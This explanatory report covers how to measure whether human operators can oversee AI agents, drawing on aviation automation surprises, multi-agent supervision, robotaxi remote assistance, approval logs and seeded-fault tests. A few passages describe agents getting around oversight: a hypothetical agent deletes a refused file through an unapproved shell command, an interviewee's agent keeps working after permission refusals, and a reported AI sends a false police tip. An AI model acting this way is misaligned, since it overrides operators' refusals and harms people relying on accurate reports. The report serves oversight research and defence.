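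Most of the pilots had no trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting the throttle, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite but do not use when they need them. Those three might well have answered a written question about the throttle correctly. A purely practical test would have missed that one of the four pilots who gave the right procedure did not know why it was necessary.

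The researchers also asked the pilots how they would switch off the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly told them to turn. Seven knew no way to do it, and another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. In a real emergency, a pilot who first tried a method that would not work would lose time.

Experience made a large difference in only three of the tasks. Sarter and Woods suggest this is because unusual situations rarely arise on ordinary flights, so pilots have few chances to discover what they have misunderstood. The same probably applies to an operator who has used an agent every day for a year without seeing it delete a database. The study was small, and for some events the pilots only described what they would do, but they were professionals whose training had covered this system.

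Scores also depend heavily on the questions. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share who gave complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the case. An evaluator could make the same operators look well informed or ignorant by choosing different questions, so results from two deployments are comparable only if the questions are equally hard.

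Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) describes the reports of surprises they collected from A320 pilots and their simulation of complete flights. They argue that poor awareness of what the automation is doing, and will do next, is not simply the pilots' failing. Woods and Sarter list three conditions that together make surprises most likely: the machine acts without an immediate instruction, the user doesn't fully understand the machine, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. An AI agent working through a long task could easily meet all three conditions.

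Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discovered their mistake from what the aircraft did rather than from the displays. By then the aircraft might already have flown past its assigned altitude. Similarly, an operator might find that some files are missing and only then learn that the agent can delete them.

In a survey of 200 airline pilots, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. About 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it. The pilots noticed 89% of the surprises, while an alerting system caught 7% and a colleague 5%. These figures leave out surprises that nobody noticed. Even so, asking operators to write down each time an agent does something they thought it couldn't do would be an easy way to find items for the next test, since most surprises will do no harm.

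### The autopilot that did not level off

In a well-documented case from a NASA simulator study of DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft, the autopilot surprised an airline crew. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, retells the case from an earlier report. The autopilot had one setting for how to climb and another, called altitude capture, that made it stop climbing at a chosen height.

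1. The aircraft was flying level at 2,100 feet when the crew received permission to climb to 5,000.
2. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute.
3. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Altitude capture remained armed.
4. Three seconds later, the autopilot began levelling off in preparation for 5,000 feet. It switched itself to a special mode for this, which also disarmed altitude capture. A small label on the display went blank.
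5. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This cancelled the levelling-off mode. With altitude capture no longer armed, nothing remained to stop the climb.
6. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain pressed the button to hold altitude, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding.

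Rushby calls this the "kill-the-capture" surprise. Earlier in the climb, turning the wheel would have changed only how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, but once levelling off had begun, it removed the limit. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. Nobody could have read the change on the display in a tenth of a second, so this was more a fault in the design than a lapse of attention.

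Rushby shows how a computer can search for such faults before anyone flies the aircraft. The analyst writes two simplified sets of rules, one for the real autopilot and one for what a pilot might reasonably believe. In this case, the believed rule is that altitude capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns it off. The program then works through every possible sequence of events and checks whether the two sets still agree:

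pilot expects the aircraft to stop = capture is armed or levelling off has begun

Three events are enough to break the match: the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft nears the chosen height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb. The left side is then still true, but the right side is false. The program covers every possible sequence, whereas a simulator study can try only a few. However, the analyst has to guess what pilots believe, and Rushby says the example may not match the real autopilot exactly.

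An evaluator could apply the same method to an agent's permission rules. An operator might naturally believe that refusing to let the agent delete a file keeps the file safe. The search would find the sequence in which the agent asks to use its deletion tool, the operator refuses, and the agent deletes the file with a shell command that needs no approval. The method works for fixed rules, but it would be much harder to apply when a model reviews the agent's actions, because nobody can list that model's decisions in advance.

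### Mode confusion after a handover

In aviation, "mode confusion" covers two mistakes (Rosenkrans, 2008). A crew may be wrong about which mode the system is in, or may not fully understand how it behaves in certain modes. An evaluator can tell these apart by asking operators which mode the agent is in before asking what it may do. Operators who name the wrong mode need a clearer display, while those who name the right mode but are wrong about what the agent may do need training or simpler modes.

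Taking control and giving it back can cause the first kind of confusion. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe a July 2011 test flight of an unmanned helicopter. The aircraft was flying by itself to its first waypoint when rain started and the safety pilot took over. While bringing it in to land, the pilot happened to fly over that waypoint. The software recorded the first phase of the mission as complete, but the operators' procedure did not advance. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed back control, the aircraft set off for the second waypoint. The crew expected it to head for the first and began to panic, and none of the team worked out what was happening.

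An operator who corrects a task by hand could misjudge what the agent will do next. If the operator sends one of ten invoices personally and then restarts the agent, the agent might skip that invoice, send it again or treat the whole batch as finished. A test of takeover should therefore end with the operator handing the task back and predicting the agent's next action before it resumes.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest either preventing one side from changing the state on its own or notifying the other side when it does. They warn that notification may not work with people, who may miss or misread the message. Displaying a mode change therefore does not prove that the operator knows about it.

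Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem when the automatic steering switches off and they don't notice. To measure it, researchers need to know both which mode the car is in and which mode the driver thinks it is in. Recordings of ordinary driving, like those of Wang and Zhou, show when the system switched off but not whether the driver knew. Researchers can ask drivers at random moments which mode is on, or count how often they keep their hands off the wheel after the automatic steering has switched off. But the question reminds drivers to check, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may know that the system is off.

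### What users understand about agents' permissions

Research on whether people understand permission requests long predates AI agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues examined the permissions that Android phones displayed, and *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research of this kind as evidence that users' attention and comprehension are limited. Phone permissions mostly concerned access to something, such as contacts, but an agent may request permission to run a command it has just written. The user then has to work out both what the command does and whether it suits the task.

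*Let the Agent Do It?*, from October 2026, is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees and survey respondents were different people, but explaining something aloud may also have exposed gaps that a multiple-choice question did not. Of those surveyed, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 reported both full understanding and such doubts.

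Refusing permission caused particular confusion. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the interviewee could not tell. The study recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A test of whether operators understand the agent's authority could ask them what the agent may still do after they refuse a request.

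People who check an agent's work carefully do not necessarily check its permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. Only 20% of all those surveyed logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have had no record for finding unexpected actions later.

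Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval request what the agent will do. Zhong and colleagues, who first released their analysis of file damage in April 2026, found that uninformative prompts, which showed the command but not its effects on files, contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, a few of them among the same 31, users had turned approval off or allowed everything automatically, and clearer prompts do not help people who never see them. Because people post reports when something has gone wrong, these numbers cannot show how often prompts mislead users in general.

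Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of altered and deleted files. It also asks the user about sensitive files by name when a program tries to open them, whatever command the agent used. In tests with hidden side effects, agents given the list of changes noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the other changes remained on hold for the user to reject. These tests measured how well agents correct themselves. People might still approve a harmful change after seeing it listed.

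The two surveys show that many users feel they understand their agents and still approve actions without close review. The damage reports show that even an attentive user can lack the information needed to judge a request. None of the three studies asked users to predict what their own agent could do and then tried those actions on the same configuration, so they cannot show how often an agent's authority would surprise its user, or whether most surprises would be dangerous or obstructive. None followed the same users through a mode change or a long session. A first study could ask 100 people to predict which irreversible actions their agent can take, then try each action on a copy of their setup. That would be enough to estimate the share of users with at least one dangerous surprise to within about 10 percentage points.

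## Measuring one person who supervises several agents

An operator who knows exactly what an agent may do can still stop it too late while attending to another. A test with one agent cannot show this, so the evaluator has to find out how many agents a person can supervise and still respond to problems in time.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied the same question for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe three quantities that carry over to AI agents:

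- Neglect time is how long an agent keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it.
- Interaction time is how long the operator takes to get the agent back to an acceptable state, including working out what is wrong.
- Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can handle at once.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent runs acceptably for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the formula gives 27 / 3 + 1 = 10 agents. While one agent works alone for 27 minutes, the operator spends 3 minutes on each of the other nine. This schedule works only if the agents need help in perfect rotation.

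In practice, two agents may need help at the same time, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 6 minutes on average before the operator gets to it, fan-out falls to 27 / (3 + 6) + 1 = 4. Each agent then needs help for 9 minutes out of every 36, so on average one of the four agents needs help at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

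Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it makes progress before its performance drops below a set minimum. But they point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent can write code quickly for half an hour based on a wrong assumption. An evaluator who stops timing only when the agent asks a question would count that whole half hour as acceptable work. It is safer to review finished runs and measure neglect time only up to the first serious error.

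Operators also don't leave agents alone for exactly as long as they safely could. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can, and found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. If an operator spends 3 minutes checking each agent after every 5 minutes of work, the formula gives a fan-out of less than three, even if the agents could have run for 27 minutes.

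Interaction time is hard to log because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out directly and used their equation to calculate interaction effort. If agents have a neglect time of 27 minutes and a test shows that one person can handle only four, each agent takes 27 / (4 − 1) = 9 minutes of attention and waiting per cycle, even if the log shows only 3 minutes of activity.

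### Busy operators and unaware operators

An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Giving the operator fewer agents helps with the first problem, and a clearer notification helps with the second.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of them in the military or training to be officers. Each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in one session and 13 in the other.

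| What the drone was waiting for | How the researchers identified it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The operator to solve its problem | Time from selecting the drone to sending it a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | The operator was busy, then went straight to the waiting drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator to notice | A drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 seconds |

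Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the software people used.

The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Its users had less to do but still missed some problems. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

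By recording which agent the operator is working on at each moment, an evaluator can separate the time a request waits because the operator is busy with another agent from the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed it. If a request waits 7 minutes and the operator spends the first 2 on another agent and the other 5 idle, the queue caused 2 minutes of the delay and failure to notice caused 5.

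### How the queue grows

Agents still have to queue when the operator notices every request at once. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = average answer time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the operator is busy. If an answer takes 3 minutes on average, 10 requests an hour keep the operator busy half the time, and the average wait is 3 minutes. With 18 requests an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 27 minutes.

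| Requests an hour | Time the operator is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 14 | 70% | 7 minutes | 26% |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, about a quarter of the requests in this example wait over 10 minutes, which may exceed the time budget. An operator who is free 30% of the time may therefore be unable to take on another agent.

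The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that answer times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that one operator is always available and answers in order of arrival. If every answer takes exactly 3 minutes, the average waits are half as long as the formula predicts. If the operator takes breaks or has other work, the waits are longer.

Requests from agents are often not independent. If ten agents lose access to the same database and all ask for help at once, the last one waits 27 minutes and the average wait is 13.5 minutes, even though the operator receives only 10 requests that hour.

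The formula also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue is, but an agent that is waiting for an answer usually doesn't send another request. A version for a fixed number of agents allows for this. The table applies that version to the earlier example, assuming that neglect times and answer times vary randomly, with averages of 27 minutes and 3 minutes.

| Agents | Average wait | Fan-out calculated with that wait |
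|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 minutes | 7.6 |
| 6 | 2.2 minutes | 6.2 |
| 7 | 2.9 minutes | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 minutes | 4.0 |

With ten agents, queueing alone produces the 6-minute wait in the example, which gives a fan-out of 4. With four agents, the wait would be only about 1 minute, which gives a fan-out of more than 7. With six agents, the calculated fan-out is also about six. An evaluator should therefore measure waiting with the number of agents the operator will actually supervise. The true limit is probably lower than six, because the table leaves out problems the operator doesn't notice.

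Operators can shorten the queue by sharing it. Two people who share 36 requests an hour are each as busy as one person with 18, but the average wait falls from 27 minutes to about 13. But an operator who didn't set up a task has to learn about it before answering, so each answer takes longer.

### A tool for supervising several coding agents

For *ParallelPilot* (September 2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 software developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three agents at once. The signals the developers missed most often were errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could wait for an answer until the developer happened to look at it.

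The researchers built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side without conflict, logs each agent's work, and shows all the agents on a dashboard. An agent's card blinks when the agent needs attention. Sixteen developers then worked on two small projects with six tasks each, one with the tool and one without, with 20 minutes for each project.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
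| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

With the tool, participants completed 63% more tasks per minute and felt that they noticed much more, but the differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. One participant preferred working without the tool, partly because they were "not thinking as hard" with it.

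The study shows how many agents people ran, which may be more than they could properly oversee. Participants did not have to review or merge the code, which can take up much of the interaction time in real work. The researchers planted no faults. Nearly all the participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and they worked for Microsoft, which developed the tool.

An evaluator could record the work completed, both causes of delay and the operator's hit rate on seeded faults while the same people supervise two, four and eight agents on different days. Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding the point where adding robots stops improving performance. But if the hit rate falls or waits exceed the time budget while output is still rising, the safe number of agents is lower than the most productive number.

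### When agents share one person's attention

One agent's question can delay the operator's answers to all the other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this mathematically. Each agent lacks one fact it needs, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the operator a question. The operator is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, notifications and answers, and the best policy has the lowest expected total penalty.

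The model shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. An agent with other work can ask at once and carry on, but one with nothing else to do may be better off searching first, since it would sit idle while it waited for an answer. In one of the paper's examples, when an agent is given one extra unit of independent work, the probability that the operator has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, yet asking early is still the best policy for that agent. An evaluator who simply preferred agents that ask fewer questions would penalise this agent for sensible behaviour.

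Agents should also keep searching after they ask a question and withdraw it if they find the answer. In the same example, this lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the operator again answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. The agent can ask earlier because it no longer has to stop searching when it asks. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting that Wang and colleagues examined, but in 19% to 40% of those settings the operator gave more answers.

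Unnecessary questions also delay necessary ones. If an operator gets 18 requests an hour and agents withdraw four before the operator reaches them, the average wait falls from 27 minutes to roughly 7. Withdrawal suits questions about missing facts, but an agent should not be able to withdraw a request for permission and then go ahead anyway.

The order of answers also matters, and the operator can't choose it by scoring each question separately. In the paper's example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't find the answer. If these are the only two tasks, the operator should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the operator can give, the operator should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the operator free for the third task.

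Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three simpler rules, such as always asking. Compared with a policy that ignores delays to other tasks, it reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

The researchers also tested the method with a language model making purchasing decisions. When searching was expensive, the method saved 11.2% compared with the policy that ignores other tasks if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2% comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. A program simulated the person, and the model treats every answer as correct, however many questions pile up.

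### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies already have small teams helping thousands of cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to 4,488, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, so the ratio may have changed.

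Waymo's remote staff wait in a pool, and software assigns each request to someone who is free. Because the staff do not continuously monitor cars, the 43 cars are not a measured fan-out. With 70 people on duty at all times, the pool provides 11,760 hours a week, or less than 2 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, so the cars have to handle nearly everything by themselves.

Waymo gives a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, which covers only data transmission. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says the average time from a car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds", but gives no exact figure or worst case. It adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, much like the agents that withdraw their questions in Wang and colleagues' model.

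Waymo's remote staff can check whether a car is clean or occupied, give it information about an unclear situation, and suggest a path around an obstacle. They cannot steer, brake or drive, and the car can reject their advice. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but in February Waymo said it had used this only in training. Tesla's letter says its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

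None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate neglect time or how busy the staff are. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

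During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed remote help at once. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead lights that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles, and says the cars also lost their mobile connection.

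Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. AI agents that share files or wait for each other's results could block each other in the same way.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Companies can also reduce the number of machines that need help. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when needed, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A company could similarly pause some of its AI agents when their operator is too busy. An evaluator can test such a plan in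 a copy of the system by cutting off a service that all the agents use and timing how long the last request waits.

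## Monitoring live use and deciding whether the human check is good enough

Once people work with an agent every day, its logs record each approval, refusal and interruption with almost no extra work. These logs show what operators did, but not how carefully they thought about it, so an evaluator also needs incident records and the results of tests with planted faults to decide whether the human check is good enough.

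### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which alone could explain the high approval rate.

Suppose 2 of an operator's 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful operator refuses both, along with 28 harmless but unwanted actions. A careless operator who refuses 30 prompts at random has a 94% chance of approving both dangerous actions. Both operators have an approval rate of 97%, because dangerous actions are so rare here that refusing all of them lowers the rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

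Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently think about some requests. But they may reject a safe plan because they would prefer to do the work another way. Careful reviewers would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands if those were the shares they didn't want. An earlier Anthropic article reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could mean that people are reading less, that the agent makes fewer unwanted requests, or that the users who refused most have moved to another mode.

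Other entries in the log help to tell careful and careless operators apart. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 97% | 97% |
| Median time to approve a short, familiar command | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Median time to approve a long or risky command | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Risky commands for which the operator opened the details | 60% | 2% |
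| Commands edited before approval | 4% | 0% |
| Seeded faults caught | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

An operator can reasonably approve a simple request, such as listing a folder, in less than 20 seconds. It is more worrying if the operator doesn't slow down for a difficult request. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time.

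All of these signs can have innocent explanations. Practice makes people read faster, and a better agent gives them less to disagree with. A long approval time may mean that the operator was away from the screen. Seeded faults are stronger evidence because the evaluator knows the right answer, so the logs are most useful for deciding where to plant them.

### Actions that never reach a prompt

An approval log doesn't record actions the agent can take without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% had allowed any shell command and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval.

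The evaluator should therefore measure the share of dangerous actions that a person sees and multiply it by the share of those that the person stops, as with a detector's notifications. If the agent shows the operator 60% of dangerous actions and the operator stops half of those, the human check stops 30% of all dangerous actions, though an evaluator who looked only at the prompts would put it at 50%.

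Standing rules should also lower the approval rate, because they remove prompts that people would have approved anyway. If an operator adds many rules and still approves 97% of the remaining prompts, the evaluator should find out why.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's study of early 2026 found that experienced users auto-approve more sessions than new users (over 40% by 750 sessions, compared with about 20%) and also interrupt more turns (around 9%, compared with 5%). This could reflect closer monitoring, but Anthropic notes that it could also reflect harder tasks, which need more human input, and default settings that steered new users towards approving each action.

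Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have given the agent more freedom from their first week. Measuring how much they changed would require following the same people over time.

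The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Whether that is too few interruptions depends on how many turns contained a problem. Interventions can also become less frequent because less is going wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

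Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. These figures are upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

### Planting faults in everyday work

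Repeating seeded tests during normal work can show whether operators' attention is fading. If each of ten operators gets one planted fault a week, the team gets 130 in a 13-week quarter. If the team misses no more than 7 of them, we can say with 95% confidence that its average miss rate is below 10%.

The same test gives little information about any one person. An operator who catches all 13 of their faults could still have a miss rate of about one in five. This is a good reason to keep individual results out of performance reviews, and another is that staff may resent being tested in secret.

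Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes. It can also distort the behaviour it measures. If a company rewards long review times, people may leave prompts open while they do something else. A fair programme would include some safeguards:

- The company tells staff that tests take place, what it records and who can see the results.

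- A missed fault leads to a break, a change of task or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and does not affect pay.
- Testing stops during a real incident.
- Managers see results for the team, and the company deletes individual results after a fixed period.

Operators also need a reason to look carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the work they approve. If a company plants faults but still rewards staff for the number of tasks they finish, they will probably keep missing faults.

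### How long a problem stays hidden

Incident records can show how long problems go unnoticed. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so the delay probably did little harm.

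The two months combine two delays that have different remedies. Detection delay runs from the first trace of the problem until someone recognises it, and better monitoring can shorten it. Reporting delay runs from then until the people affected hear about it, and depends on the organisation's procedures. An incident record should therefore give separate dates for the action, its first trace, its detection and the report to those affected. It should also state who found the problem, because a company that learns of its agent's mistakes mainly from complaints has a weak human check.

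Detection looks faster than it is for recent incidents because those that take longer to find haven't been counted yet. A review at the end of December includes a December incident only if somebody found it within the month. It misses one that stays hidden until February. The evaluator should group incidents by when they happened and treat the figures for the latest months as incomplete.

Sampling the logs is also a slow way to find rare problems. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of sessions each week, a single bad session has a 5% chance of being in the sample. A fault that occurs in one session every week would take 20 weeks to find on average, even if the reviewer recognised it on first reading.

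### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed for financial firms in September 2026, includes the quality of human review in its description of an agent. A Profile records a testable claim that a particular deployment works reliably, and states the level of autonomy, setting, kinds of action and controls to which the claim applies. It covers the model together with its tools, credentials and settings, since the same model can be harmless in one configuration and dangerous in another.

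There are five levels of autonomy:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action |
| T1 | Carries out single actions when a person asks for each one |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard |
| T4 | Works without approval while software blocks actions outside its limits |

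A T2 rating depends on logs showing that reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. A setting that requires approval is not enough. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the Profile classes the agent as T3, because in practice it is doing the whole task without a real check. Hsu and colleagues also recommend planting harmless but incorrect proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch. They give no cut-off for reflexive approval, so each firm has to choose its own.

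Such an agent may be less safe than one designed for T3. An agent designed to work alone asks for help when it is uncertain, whereas one designed for constant approval may present its riskiest action in the same way as all its others. Reclassifying the agent is more honest, but the firm still has to add requests for help and test the handoffs.

Each profile also includes a level for the strength of its evidence. At Level 1, the firm compiles documents and configuration settings without running any tests. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. The overall level is the lowest achieved for autonomy, setting, actions or controls. A bank with independently tested controls but an untested claim about human approval would therefore be at Level 1. Even an independent assessor needs the bank's own approval logs, because a laboratory test cannot show how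 the bank's staff behave in their daily work.

### Writing the pass marks

An organisation can derive its pass marks from the harm it is willing to accept:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable yearly loss / (dangerous actions a year × loss from each)

Suppose an agent that pays invoices attempts 20 dangerous payments a year, each of which would lose £10,000. If the company can tolerate losing £20,000 a year, the human check can fail on at most 10% of these payments. The check fails if the operator misses the payment, or notices it but acts too late to stop it. An operator who misses 5% and is too late for 5% of the rest fails on 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), which is just within the limit.

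The table sets out possible pass marks for this invented agent, with 95% confidence for missed faults and late takeovers.

| Measure | Pass mark | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Operators miss fewer than 5% of dangerous payments | 59 seeded faults with no misses, or 93 with one |
| Late takeovers | Fewer than 5% exceed the time budget | 59 takeovers with none late, or 93 with one |
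| Burden | Less than 45 minutes a day, and no more than 10 requests in any 10 minutes | Two weeks of logs, with resumption lag measured separately |
| Dangerous authority surprises | None about an irreversible action | Every operator's predictions, checked against a copy of the system |

A company that cannot plant so many faults could apply the 10% limit to missed and late responses combined. It would then need only 29 planted faults, if none is missed or answered late. Separate figures for missed and late responses would still help it decide what to fix.

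The agent should have to pass every measure, because a light workload does not make up for operators wrongly believing that the agent asks before paying. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which firms set minimum results before testing and cannot issue a Profile if any critical result falls below its minimum, however good the average is.

The organisation also has to decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear. If operators fail on 2 of 29 faults, the observed failure rate is 7%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 23%, so the test doesn't show whether they meet the 10% limit. Until further tests give a clear result, the company could lower the agent's payment limit or require a second person's approval.

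### When to test again

A pass applies only to the arrangement the evaluator tested. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally cancel a Profile, including a new setting, kinds of action with more serious consequences, the removal of an important control, and any change to the model or its software that could alter the tested behaviour. They also mention a stricter option, in which a Profile expires after a fixed number of days unless the firm renews it with new evidence.

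The evaluator should also test again when operators change, when each person supervises more agents, or when the prompts look different. A long quiet period is another reason to retest, because operators who have seen no problems for months may have stopped looking for them.

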